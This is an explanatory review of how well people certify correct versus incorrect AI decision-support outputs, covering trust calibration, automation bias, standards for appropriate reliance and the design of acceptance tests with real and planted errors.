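# Calibrating human trust in AI decision support: whether users certify correct outputs more often than incorrect ones

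## Trust, reliance and certification: the background

An AI decision-support tool proposes an answer, such as a diagnosis, a contract clause or a software fix, and a person decides whether to use it. The person certifies, or accepts, an output by recording that it is correct or fit to use, or by adopting it as their own decision. Researchers use "calibrating trust" to mean matching people's readiness to accept outputs to how good the outputs are. At a minimum, users should certify correct outputs more often than incorrect ones. How much more often depends on the stakes, and researchers disagree about the standard.

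### One batch of recommendations

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 68 health professionals (59 registered nurses and nine physicians) through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional patient cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation drafted with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Ten of the recommendations were correct and eleven were deliberately wrong, so the AI was right 48% of the time. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the researchers set this accuracy themselves, so it does not reflect the model's age. A physician had determined the correct answers beforehand, and these served as the ground truth, meaning the independently established answers used to score each output. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated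 their trust in it before learning whether it was correct.

Every decision falls into one of four cells.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 568 (83.5%) | 112 (16.5%) | 680 |
| Incorrect recommendation | 374 (50%) | 374 (50%) | 748 |
| Total | 942 (66%) | 486 (34%) | 1,428 |

Two of the cells count errors. Participants accepted a wrong recommendation in 374 decisions and rejected a right one in 112. The correct-acceptance rate, the share of correct outputs that users accept, was 83.5%. The false-acceptance rate, the share of incorrect outputs that they accept, was 50%. Half of the participants worked under a 45-second limit, and the researchers counted 50 unrecorded answers as rejections. Excluding those answers raises the two rates only slightly, to 87% and 52%.

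The participants accepted correct advice more often than incorrect advice, by about 33 percentage points, but they still accepted half of the incorrect advice. These percentages can't be assumed to hold on a hospital ward, because no clinic would buy a tool that is wrong more often than right, nobody independently checked the participants' professional credentials, and only points in a game depended on the answers.

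Overtrust means accepting outputs that one should have rejected or checked, and undertrust means rejecting outputs that one should have accepted. Studies that measure only behaviour usually call these overreliance and underreliance. The two errors are rarely equally harmful. For example, a false acceptance can put a patient on the wrong drug, while a false rejection discards help that the clinician may have needed. A single accepted error is weak evidence of overtrust, because some errors would pass any reasonable check.

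### An attitude, a behaviour and a recorded verdict

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See whose definition researchers still repeat, describes trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a tool's output. Lee and See connect the two using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about a tool shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic system and still not switch it on, because there is no time or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

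People may also rely on a tool they distrust, for example because checking its output would take an hour and the work is due in ten minutes. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, describes students who trusted human teaching staff more but relied on AI because it was available at any hour and nobody would see their mistakes. Interviews can establish that this happens, but they are a poor guide to how often.

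Trust and reliance are only loosely related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's scores on a trust questionnaire with their tendency to follow an AI's recommendations and found a correlation of 0.43, with trust scores accounting for about 18% of the variation in following advice. The paper calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance", which blurs Lee and See's distinction between the two.

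Certification is a recorded verdict, distinct from both trust and reliance. In an experiment like that of Choudhury and colleagues, it coincides with reliance because nothing happens after the participant clicks. At work, the two can differ. A doctor may click "accept" to clear a dialogue box and then treat the patient on other grounds, or a lawyer may decline to endorse a draft and still copy two paragraphs from it.

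In *EduPanel* (2026), experts scored how far they agreed with the outputs of a system that used three language-model agents to assess teaching videos. The researchers had planted errors in the outputs behind about a quarter of the expert ratings. If a low agreement score counts as a rejection, the experts accepted 90% of the correct outputs and 56% of the planted errors. They could also revise their own ratings of the videos after seeing the AI's, and they did so in 17% of instances where the AI was correct and 21% where it was wrong. So their agreement scores separated correct outputs from incorrect ones fairly well, but their revisions hardly did. One explanation for part of this is that an expert who thinks the AI is wrong has no reason to change a rating. Even so, an evaluator who logged only the revisions would have missed most of what the experts had noticed.

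Ordinary usage records are similarly limited. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, points out that such records contain what users say next but little about their beliefs and later decisions.

The nurses and physicians in the opening case also rated their trust on a seven-point scale. After statistical adjustment, they rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than right ones, yet they still accepted half of the wrong ones. This is striking because the trust score averaged in a question about how likely the participant was to act on the advice, which should have brought the score closer to behaviour. Choudhury and colleagues caution that an average difference cannot establish that any one person saw an error and accepted it anyway, and that the particular cases, or their order, may explain some of the gap in trust. But the result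 does rule out using trust ratings as a substitute for acceptance decisions. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, similarly concludes that a high or low trust score cannot by itself establish good judgement.

### From control rooms to AI

Engineers and psychologists studied this problem in factories and cockpits long before language models were in use. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, where automatic controllers had taken over the routine work and human operators watched for faults. Operators who only watch lose the skills they need when they must step in. Their attention also lapses. Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Plants tried to force attention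 by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The same problem probably applies to sign-off boxes, which people can tick without checking the output.

Another irony, which Bainbridge called more serious, is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working well. The operator cannot retrace the computer's decisions in real time and can only judge, at some higher level, whether they are "acceptable". If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor had "an impossible task".

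That conclusion is too strong for many present uses of AI. A reviewer can check an output against outside evidence without being better at the task than the AI. A lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists even if the AI writes better than the lawyer does, and a programmer can run the tests. Bainbridge's argument still holds when the reviewer has only unaided judgment to rely on and the tool's answers are better.

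In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the field the terms use, misuse, disuse and abuse, to which overtrust and undertrust were later added. Use is an operator's choice to turn automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. They say false alarms are a common cause, often because designers ignored how rare the dangerous condition was. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks and an alarm goes off in 1% of the normal ones, operators will hear about ten false alarms for every real fault, and may reasonably stop listening. Abuse is the automation of a function by designers or managers without regard for its effect on human performance. The term is useful because a high false-acceptance rate may be partly the fault of whoever gave one reviewer 400 outputs to sign in a morning.

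Seven years later, Lee and See asked what it would mean for trust to match an automated system's capabilities. Their review gives examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See use three concepts to describe how well trust matches capability.

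Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is what Lee and See call distrust. (Confidence calibration, by contrast, concerns whether an AI that states 80% confidence is right 80% of the time.) Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. If one tool is right 60% of the time and another 95%, and a user trusts them almost equally, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. A user with high functional specificity might trust a legal research tool to summarise a judgment but not to supply citations, and a user with high temporal specificity would trust it less while its database is out of date.

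For someone who certifies outputs one at a time, specificity matters most, and in a more demanding form than Lee and See described when they wrote about functions, modes and changing conditions. The four-cell table shows whether people accept a correct recommendation and reject an incorrect one from the same tool on the same afternoon. A user can judge the tool's overall quality accurately and still fail to do this.

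### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias, a frequent topic in this literature, is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea from aviation research to clinical decision support. The bias can produce errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Reviewers can make both kinds of error. For example, a reviewer who signs off a radiology report that leaves out a fracture makes an error of omission, even though every sentence in the report is true.

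Why people do this is less settled. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) contrasts a cognitive-heuristic account, roughly that people accept the machine's answer to save effort, with an overtrust account, roughly that they think too highly of the machine. The difference matters in practice because telling users about a tool's true accuracy might correct an inflated opinion of it, but would do much less for somebody who is short of time.

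Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion*. They found that people lose confidence in an algorithmic forecaster faster than in a human one after seeing both make the same mistake. People who had seen the algorithm err were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

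That work predates current AI, and later researchers have also found the reverse, a preference for algorithmic advice called algorithm appreciation. By the seventeenth case, each clinician in the opening example had seen at least seven wrong recommendations and received feedback every time, yet 53 of the 68 still accepted the seventeenth recommendation, which was correct. Without a human adviser for comparison, this result does not test algorithm aversion itself, but seeing errors clearly did not stop most of these clinicians from accepting the system's advice.

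### What an overall acceptance rate leaves out

Vendors and managers often have one number, such as "users accepted 85% of suggestions". Suppose a tool makes 400 suggestions, 340 right and 60 wrong, and three reviewers each go through all of them.

| | Correct suggestions accepted | Incorrect suggestions accepted | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 340 of 340 (100%) | 0 of 60 (0%) | 85% |
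| Reviewer B | 289 of 340 (85%) | 51 of 60 (85%) | 85% |
| Reviewer C | 280 of 340 (82%) | 60 of 60 (100%) | 85% |

Reviewer A is perfect. Reviewer B could have produced the same result without reading anything, and Reviewer C does slightly worse. Yet if we treat trust only as a level, Reviewer B looks perfectly calibrated, because B accepts 85% of the output of a tool that is right 85% of the time.

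A published figure has the same problem. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, from October 2026, tested an image-reading AI with otology professors and residents. In 499 assessments the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, and the clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 395 of them, or 79%. That percentage alone could reflect either sensible deference or surrender, but the study also scored the final diagnoses. Of the 395 accepted answers, 379 were correct and 16 were wrong. Clinicians rejected the AI's answer in the other 104 cases. Their own final diagnosis was correct in 33 of these, so the AI must have been wrong there. In the remaining 71 the clinician was wrong, and the AI could have been right or wrong. Depending on how those 71 divide, the AI was right in 76% to 90% of the disagreements, the correct-acceptance rate was between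 84% and 100%, and the false-acceptance rate was between 13% and 33%. The clinicians evidently did accept correct answers more often than incorrect ones.

The overall acceptance rate also changes with the AI's accuracy, even when users behave the same way, because it averages their acceptance rates for correct and incorrect outputs, weighted by how often each occurs. If the clinicians in the opening case had still accepted 83.5% of correct outputs and 50% of incorrect ones, but had used a tool that was right 95% of the time, their overall acceptance rate would have risen from 66% to 82%. On a dashboard, this would have looked like growing trust, although the clinicians would still have accepted half of the AI's errors.

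*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Eight reported how often users agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often users switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis object that neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct. An acceptance log doesn't record which outputs were correct, so someone has to establish that separately before comparing how often users accept correct and incorrect ones.

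## Deciding what counts as appropriate trust

A tester who measures how often users accept correct outputs and how often they accept incorrect ones still has to decide which rates are good enough. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, a study of decision support in factories, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note that the field has no agreed norm for acceptance rates.

Researchers also disagree about terms. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) examined 65 papers and found several competing definitions of "appropriate trust" alone. Some define it as a belief that matches what the system can do. Another defines it as the share of tasks on which people followed correct predictions and ignored wrong ones, which is the same as the accuracy of their final decisions. Many researchers don't define it. *Interacting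 with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) puts the figure at 75% of articles, citing the same review.

Most of these definitions come down to one of five standards:

- **Rate matching:** users accept the same share of outputs as the AI gets right.
- **Separation:** users accept correct outputs more often than incorrect ones.
- **The case-by-case ideal:** users accept every correct output and reject every incorrect one.
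- **The cost rule:** users accept an output when its chance of being correct is high enough, given what each kind of mistake costs.
- **Warranted trust:** users trust the system because it is trustworthy, so their trust would change if the system got better or worse.

### Rate matching

Rate matching turns Lee and See's idea of calibration into a number. It is easy to apply because a tester needs only an acceptance log and an estimate of the AI's accuracy, not a record of which outputs were wrong. A user who accepted every correct output and rejected every incorrect one would also meet this standard.

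Users can accept AI answers at a rate that matches the AI's accuracy and still decide badly, as Reviewers B and C did in the earlier example. Suppose an AI answers yes/no questions and is right 80% of the time. A user who cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones accepts 80% of them at random and takes the opposite answer for the rest. This user accepts a right answer in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and overturns a wrong one in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so 68% of the final answers are right, compared with 80% if the user had accepted every answer.

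More generally, if the AI's accuracy is *p* and the user accepts a share *a* of its answers at random, the user's final accuracy is *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). When *p* is above one half, this rises with *a*. A user who cannot judge individual answers should therefore accept all of them, since matching the acceptance rate to the AI's accuracy lowers the user's final accuracy.

A user who matched the rate but accepted every error, like Reviewer C, would do even worse, accepting only 60 right answers out of 100 and finishing with 60% accuracy. So users who accept 80% of outputs can end up with any accuracy from 60% to 100%.

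The comparison is useful only when users accept more outputs than the AI gets right, because at least the surplus must then be wrong. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, clinicians accepted 942 recommendations when only 680 were correct, so at least 262 of those they accepted were wrong (the actual number was 374). Such a surplus justifies an investigation, but it doesn't show whether a careful clinician would have caught the errors.

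### Separation

The random user above fails the separation standard because they accept 80% of correct answers and 80% of incorrect ones. When the two rates are equal, a user's acceptance gives no information about whether an output is correct, so the tool's owner gains nothing from having the user check it. Separation is therefore the minimum standard. Unlike rate matching, it doesn't depend on how often the AI is right.

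This standard is easy to meet, however. A reviewer who accepts 99% of correct outputs and 98% of incorrect ones meets it, and with enough decisions even that gap would be statistically significant. The clinicians met it easily while accepting half of the errors. A single number, such as d′, can express the size of the gap, but no value is adequate for every use. How large the gap needs to be depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious each mistake is.

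### The case-by-case ideal

*Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022) states the most ambitious standard, which is that in each case people should rely on the AI when its advice is correct and on themselves when it is incorrect. This standard is attractive because it describes the result everyone wants, and because a tester who has the ground truth can score it without deciding how serious each mistake is.

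Perfectly appropriate reliance is out of reach in most real work. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) measure how close people come to it in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, and they call a perfect score a "theoretical goal" because some errors are systematic and others random. Users can learn to look out for a systematic error, such as a tool regularly misreading handwritten doses, but random errors have no pattern to learn. If all of an AI's errors were random, the best policy would be to follow the AI always or never, depending on whether it or the person was more accurate on average.

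Schemmer and colleagues therefore use a different test. They call reliance appropriate if the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone, which is known as complementarity. In their experiment, about 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was a simple text classifier, much older in design than today's language models, and the researchers picked the reviews so that it was right on half of them. Participants who saw its advice without explanations adopted correct advice in 30% of the cases where their first answer had been wrong, and incorrect advice in 28% of the cases where their first answer had been right. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced the classifier, went from 53.9% to 56.3%. Neither group did significantly better with the AI than without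 it, so the researchers concluded that reliance was not appropriate.

Complementarity is a reasonable goal for a whole system but an awkward way to grade a user. If nobody can detect an AI's errors and the AI is more accurate than the user, the user's best option is to copy it. The user would then only match the AI's accuracy, so even the best possible conduct would count as inappropriate under a complementarity standard.

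Fok and Weld object to the case-by-case ideal, which they call outcome-graded reliance (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023). They imagine two loan applicants with identical records. The AI predicts that both will repay, but one defaults. Graded by outcome, the loan officer was right to accept one prediction and wrong to accept the other, although nobody could have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld also ask whether it was a mistake to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment went badly.

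They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should accept the AI's answer when the AI can be expected to do better than the person, and reject it otherwise. For example, suppose a person is right 60% of the time at a task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI, that is good judgement, even when the AI turns out to be wrong.

People can rely on an AI perfectly, as graded by outcome, and still make poor decisions. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them see exactly when it is right. Both accept all of its correct answers and none of its incorrect ones. Avery's accuracy rises from 80% alone to 82% with the AI, and Blake's rises from 50% to 55%, so Blake is still wrong almost half the time even though their reliance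 is equally good.

Grading by strategy has a weakness, which is that it is unclear what information the "expected" result should be based on. Fok and Weld list several possibilities, including the AI's past accuracy and the features of the particular case. Experienced photographers, for instance, override a camera's automatic exposure when they see snow. A reviewer who never opens the source document behind an AI summary can honestly say that a tool with 95% accuracy was likely to be right. But if opening the document would have taken ten seconds and exposed the error, the strategy was still poor. A tester has to decide beforehand what a competent user could look at in the time available, and judge the strategy against that.

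Outcomes are still useful evidence. One accepted error may be bad luck, but luck tends to even out over several hundred decisions, so it makes sense to record outcomes and judge the strategy by their rates.

### The cost rule

Fok and Weld's version of strategy grading treats all mistakes as equally bad, while the cost rule allows some to be worse than others. Let *p* be the chance that a particular output is correct, given everything the user can see. Let the loss L_a be how much worse it is to accept an incorrect output than to reject it, and let the loss L_r be how much worse it is to reject a correct output than to accept it.

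If the user accepts, the output is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)L_a. If the user rejects, the output was right with probability *p*, so the expected loss is *p*L_r. Accepting is better when

(1 − *p*)L_a < *p*L_r,

which rearranges to

*p* > L_a / (L_a + L_r).

Suppose that accepting a wrong drug dose is nine times as bad as discarding a right one, so that L_a = 9 and L_r = 1. The threshold is then 9/10, so the clinician should accept a dose only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. At 80%, the expected loss is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for accepting and 0.8 for rejecting. At 95%, it is 0.45 for accepting and 0.95 for rejecting. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. It is lower still when wrongly rejecting is the worse mistake. If the AI suggests a second look at a scan, and missing a tumour would be 19 times as bad as a wasted look,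 the radiologist should accept any suggestion with more than a 5% chance of being right.

Users can often check the output before deciding. A check that always reveals the truth is worth making if the loss from checking is smaller than both of the expected losses above. For the dose that is 95% likely to be right, the loss from checking must be less than 0.45, or about half the loss from discarding a correct dose.

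The rule also gives a way to judge whether a gap between the two acceptance rates is large enough. The table shows the total loss over 1,000 outputs at the clinicians' rates (83.5% of correct outputs accepted, 50% of incorrect ones), compared with accepting everything and rejecting everything. The loss values are invented, and the lower rows assume that the clinicians would behave the same way with a much better tool, which they might not.

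| AI accuracy and costs | Clinicians' rates | Accept everything | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48%, L_a = 1, L_r = 1 | 339 | 520 | 480 |
| 48%, L_a = 9, L_r = 1 | 2,419 | 4,680 | 480 |
| 95%, L_a = 1, L_r = 1 | 182 | 50 | 950 |
| 95%, L_a = 9, L_r = 1 | 382 | 450 | 950 |

In two of the four rows, the clinicians' judgement is worth having. In the second row, they would have done far better to ignore the tool. In the third, they would have done better to accept everything, because the correct outputs they reject outweigh the errors they catch. The gap between their two rates is the same in all four rows, so the separation standard can't distinguish these situations.

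In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) develop this kind of reasoning into a method for analysing experiments. They consider only the cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and calculate how often an ideally rational decision-maker would follow the AI to get the highest expected payoff. That frequency is the appropriate level of reliance. Following the AI more often is overreliance, and less often is underreliance.

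They then divide a user's losses into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 yes/no questions about photographs. The AI is right on 90% of the 50 sharp photographs and 30% of the 50 blurred ones. The user does best by following the AI only on the sharp ones, which gives 45 + 35 = 80 right answers. A user who follows the AI in 50 cases chosen at random has the right level of reliance but gets only 50 right, so the whole shortfall of 30 is discrimination loss. Another user, who follows the AI on all the sharp photographs and 20 of the blurred ones, relies on it too much but gets 72 right.

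Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which online participants answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants followed the AI too often, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this did little harm to their performance. Most of the harm came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling such users to trust the AI less would therefore have addressed the smaller problem. That practical point still holds, although the AI in the experiment is long out of date.

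The cost rule also has weaknesses. Somebody has to set L_a and L_r, and the patient, the doctor and the hospital's insurer may choose different values. Users also rarely know *p*, and a tester can't observe it directly. Guo and colleagues estimate it by grouping similar cases, but when every case is a different piece of text, very narrow groups fit noise in the data and very broad ones discard information that a user could have used. They therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound for the best possible performance. Someone running a smaller test could use a cruder method, such as repeating the analysis with L_a at 3, 9 and 30 times L_r to see whether the conclusion changes.

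### Warranted trust

The standards so far concern what users decide. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, focus more on why people trust a system. They call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A system is trustworthy, in their sense, if it can keep to a particular "contract", such as giving accurate answers or not discriminating by race. They insist that the contract be explicit, since a system can be trustworthy in one respect and not in another.

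Their main example is a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better models and better-looking software, so users who go by appearance will often be right. But if appearance causes their trust, making the model worse would not change it, so the trust is unwarranted even when the model is excellent. Mehrotra and colleagues accept that trust can therefore be appropriate, in the sense of matching what the system can do, without being warranted.

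Jacovi and colleagues propose testing users' trust by measuring it, changing how good the system really is (for example, by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right), and measuring trust again. The larger the change in trust, the more of it was warranted.

This test can reveal that users will keep accepting outputs after a bad software update, which a single measurement would miss. But a change in trust doesn't show that the level was right at any point. If acceptance falls from 98% to 90% when accuracy falls from 95% to 60%, users have responded but are still accepting far too much. The test can also be unfair to sensible users. A doctor who relies on a careful published evaluation has a good reason to trust a tool, and won't react to a secret change until some sign of it appears. The tester should therefore let users see enough evidence, such as feedback on past cases,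 for a reasonable person to notice the change.

### Three hard cases

Some errors are impossible for any user to detect. Suppose a laboratory swaps two blood samples, and an AI draws a reasonable conclusion from the wrong patient's results. A doctor who accepts it fails the case-by-case ideal but satisfies the cost rule, provided the conclusion looked likely enough to be correct. The cost rule is fairer to the doctor, but the hospital shouldn't be reassured, because its review step didn't protect the patient. One solution is to have experts review the same errors with the same information and time as the users. If the experts accept 20% of them, then 20% is a more realistic benchmark for the false-acceptance rate than zero, and the hospital needs another safeguard for the errors that remain. These cases may become more common. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and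 Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that as AI improves, its remaining errors become more convincing and harder to spot.

A user can also reject a wrong output for a bad reason. For example, a lawyer might reject a draft clause because its wording is clumsy, without noticing that it cites a repealed statute. Scoring by outcome would count this as a success, but Jacovi and colleagues would call the lawyer's distrust unwarranted because the legal error played no part in it. One decision can't show this problem, but a tester can include clumsy clauses that are legally sound and well-written ones that are not. A lawyer who judges by style will reject the sound clauses and accept the flawed ones. However, if clumsy wording tends to accompany legal errors in a particular tool's output, it is a useful warning sign, and the lawyer had some reason to rely on it.

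The last case is a user who accepts everything from a tool that is 99% accurate, such as a clerk who approves all 1,000 billing codes the tool proposes, including ten wrong ones. The clerk is one percentage point away from rate matching but fails the separation standard completely, since the acceptance rate is 100% for both correct and incorrect codes. Under the cost rule, a clerk who has no way to check should accept everything as long as a wrong code costs less than 99 times as much as discarding a right one. If a reliable check costs £1 per code and a wrong code costs £50 to put right, the expected loss from accepting a code unchecked is 50p, so the clerk should not check. If a wrong code costs £5,000, the expected loss is £50, so the clerk should check every code.

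Even when accepting every code is sensible, the clerk's trust matches the tool's current accuracy without being warranted, because the clerk would probably not notice if that accuracy fell to 80%. The company would do better to approve the codes automatically and audit a sample than to treat the clerk's approval as a check.

### What studies count as excessive

Figliè and colleagues list three criteria that researchers have used for excessive reliance. Users rely too much if they accept (i) a larger share of suggestions than the AI gets right, (ii) a larger share of incorrect suggestions than of correct ones, or (iii) a larger share of the incorrect suggestions where they would have been right unaided than of the correct suggestions where they would have been wrong unaided.

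The same people can rely on the AI too much by one criterion but not by another. The clinicians relied on it too much by criterion (i), because they accepted more recommendations than were correct, but not by criterion (ii). Criterion (ii) is very lenient, since even users who accepted everything would meet it. The clerk with the 99% accurate tool fails criterion (i) even when accepting everything is the best policy. Criterion (iii) comes closest to measuring whether the AI did more harm than good, but it requires a record of what users would have answered without help. In the hotel-review experiment, the participants who saw no explanations narrowly met this criterion, with 28% against 30%.

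Studies also differ in how they label individual decisions. Raees and Papangelis sorted their 22 experiments by how the researchers defined appropriate reliance. Ten used a "traditional" view, based on whether the final decision was correct. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues and counted only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. The remaining two used a "dominance" view, based on whether the AI's influence was helpful or harmful.

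A person who starts with a wrong answer and then adopts correct advice shows "appropriate reliance" in the traditional view and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. If the person and the AI both start with the wrong answer and the person sticks to it, this counts as overreliance in the traditional view, but Schemmer and colleagues exclude it because the AI changed nothing. Readers therefore can't compare two published overreliance rates without knowing which decisions each one includes. If a study reports how many correct and incorrect outputs users accepted, along with users' first answers if it collected them, readers can apply whichever standard they prefer.

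### Outputs that are partly right

All of these standards assume that an output is either correct or incorrect, which is often untrue of text from a language model. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user may accept one part of an answer and reject another, and that questions about careers or relationships may have no agreed right answer. For such uses, they propose judging reliance by its results. A user who relied on the AI did so appropriately if they achieved the desired outcome, and overrelied if they did not. A user who did not rely on the AI underrelied if they failed to achieve the outcome and could have achieved it only by relying on the AI.

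This extends appropriate reliance to tasks with no answer key but brings back the problem of luck. Someone who follows an AI's sound career advice and then loses the new job in a recession would count as having overrelied. Identifying underreliance also requires knowing what would have happened if the person had used the AI. This is usually guesswork for a single user, and estimating it for a group requires a randomised comparison.

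It is safer to score the parts of an output separately when they can be checked. An AI summary of a contract might make twelve statements, eleven of them accurate. A lawyer should not certify the summary if the twelfth gives the wrong termination date, but perhaps could if it misspells a witness's name. Before seeing what users accepted, whoever prepares the test has to decide which flaws make an output unfit to use.

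## Designing a test of users' acceptance decisions

Once the tester has decided which flaws make an output unfit to use, somebody has to label every output in the test as correct or incorrect. Both acceptance rates depend on these labels.

### Where the ground truth comes from

The best ground truth comes from a source that neither the AI nor the users can influence. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets of people working with AI advice, which together cover most of the options for ground truth. A laboratory examined tissue from growths filmed during colonoscopies. Researchers checked predictions of whether an offender would be rearrested against what happened over the next three years. Researchers knew which hotel reviews were fake because they had paid people to write them. When no such source exists, a panel of experts can label the cases, but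 they should do so before seeing the AI's answers, which could influence their labels.

Some outputs can't be labeled simply correct or incorrect. In a dataset on news headlines, ChatGPT 3.5 gave "unsure" answers for 65% of the true headlines. The researchers counted these answers as incorrect, which lowered the model's accuracy to 52%. Reporting them separately would be clearer, because a user who agrees that a headline is hard to judge hasn't accepted a false claim.

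A few wrong labels can badly distort the false-acceptance rate. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 outputs, 950 of them correct, and users accept 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the outputs labelled incorrect include 49 real errors and 19 correct outputs. Users accept about 10 of the errors and 17 of the correct outputs, so the measured false-acceptance rate is 27 out of 68, or 40%, twice the true rate. The correct-acceptance rate hardly changes. A second expert should therefore check every output labelled incorrect, even if there is no time to check the rest.

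*RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested how well 12 language models review code for computer chips. Most of the models at first appeared to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one source. When the researchers audited their answer key, they traced all of these misses to three faulty items. On the remaining items, nine of the models missed no bugs.

### Real errors and planted ones

A tester can use errors the AI actually made or plant errors in correct outputs. Real errors are the kind users will meet at work. Planted errors are easier to obtain in the right number, and they allow a fairer comparison, because half of the users can see the correct version of a case and the other half the incorrect version. A difference in acceptance then can't be due to the incorrect outputs involving harder cases.

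The main worry is that planted errors are too easy to spot. *RTLReviewBench* compared the two kinds on the same chip designs, and the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only nine of 504 planted ones. A planted bug often changes one visible symbol, while a bug written by a language model sits in code that the model generated to look right. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a larger gap with automated checks on answers to database questions. The checks stopped between 70% and 100% of planted errors, depending on the type, but only 44% of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself. (They also stopped at least a third of the correct answers used for comparison, so some of the planted errors would have been stopped anyway.)

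Software did the reviewing in both studies, so the gap may be larger or smaller for people. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 programming students who worked with code from GPT-4o-mini, some of it with planted bugs. Students more often responded to planted bugs by editing the code directly, and to the model's own errors by rewriting their request. Their next attempt was more likely to succeed when the bug was planted. The students could see that the code had failed its tests, so the study doesn't show how many bugs they would otherwise have accepted, but it suggests that people experience the two kinds of error differently.

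Testers can make planted errors more realistic. Pădurean and colleagues had the model write five flawed versions of a working program and used the first one that still ran but failed the tests. In the database study, researchers ran each altered query and had the model rewrite its answer to match the wrong result. If testers change a drug dose in a discharge letter, they should also change the daily total to match. They should also edit some correct outputs in the same way, keeping them correct, or users may learn to recognise the editing instead of the error. If the test includes both real and planted errors, testers should report a false-acceptance rate for each.

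### The share of incorrect outputs

If a tool is right 95% of the time, a realistic test contains 5% errors, and users spend most of their effort judging correct outputs. Raising the share of errors to 50% would even out the test, but it would probably change how people behave.

People are more likely to miss things that are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed experiments in which students decided, without AI, which images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. When 10% of the images did, the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average, even though they knew the proportion. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms. If certifying AI outputs works the same way, and errors are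 rare at work, a test with 50% errors will make users look more vigilant than they are at work and too ready to reject correct outputs.

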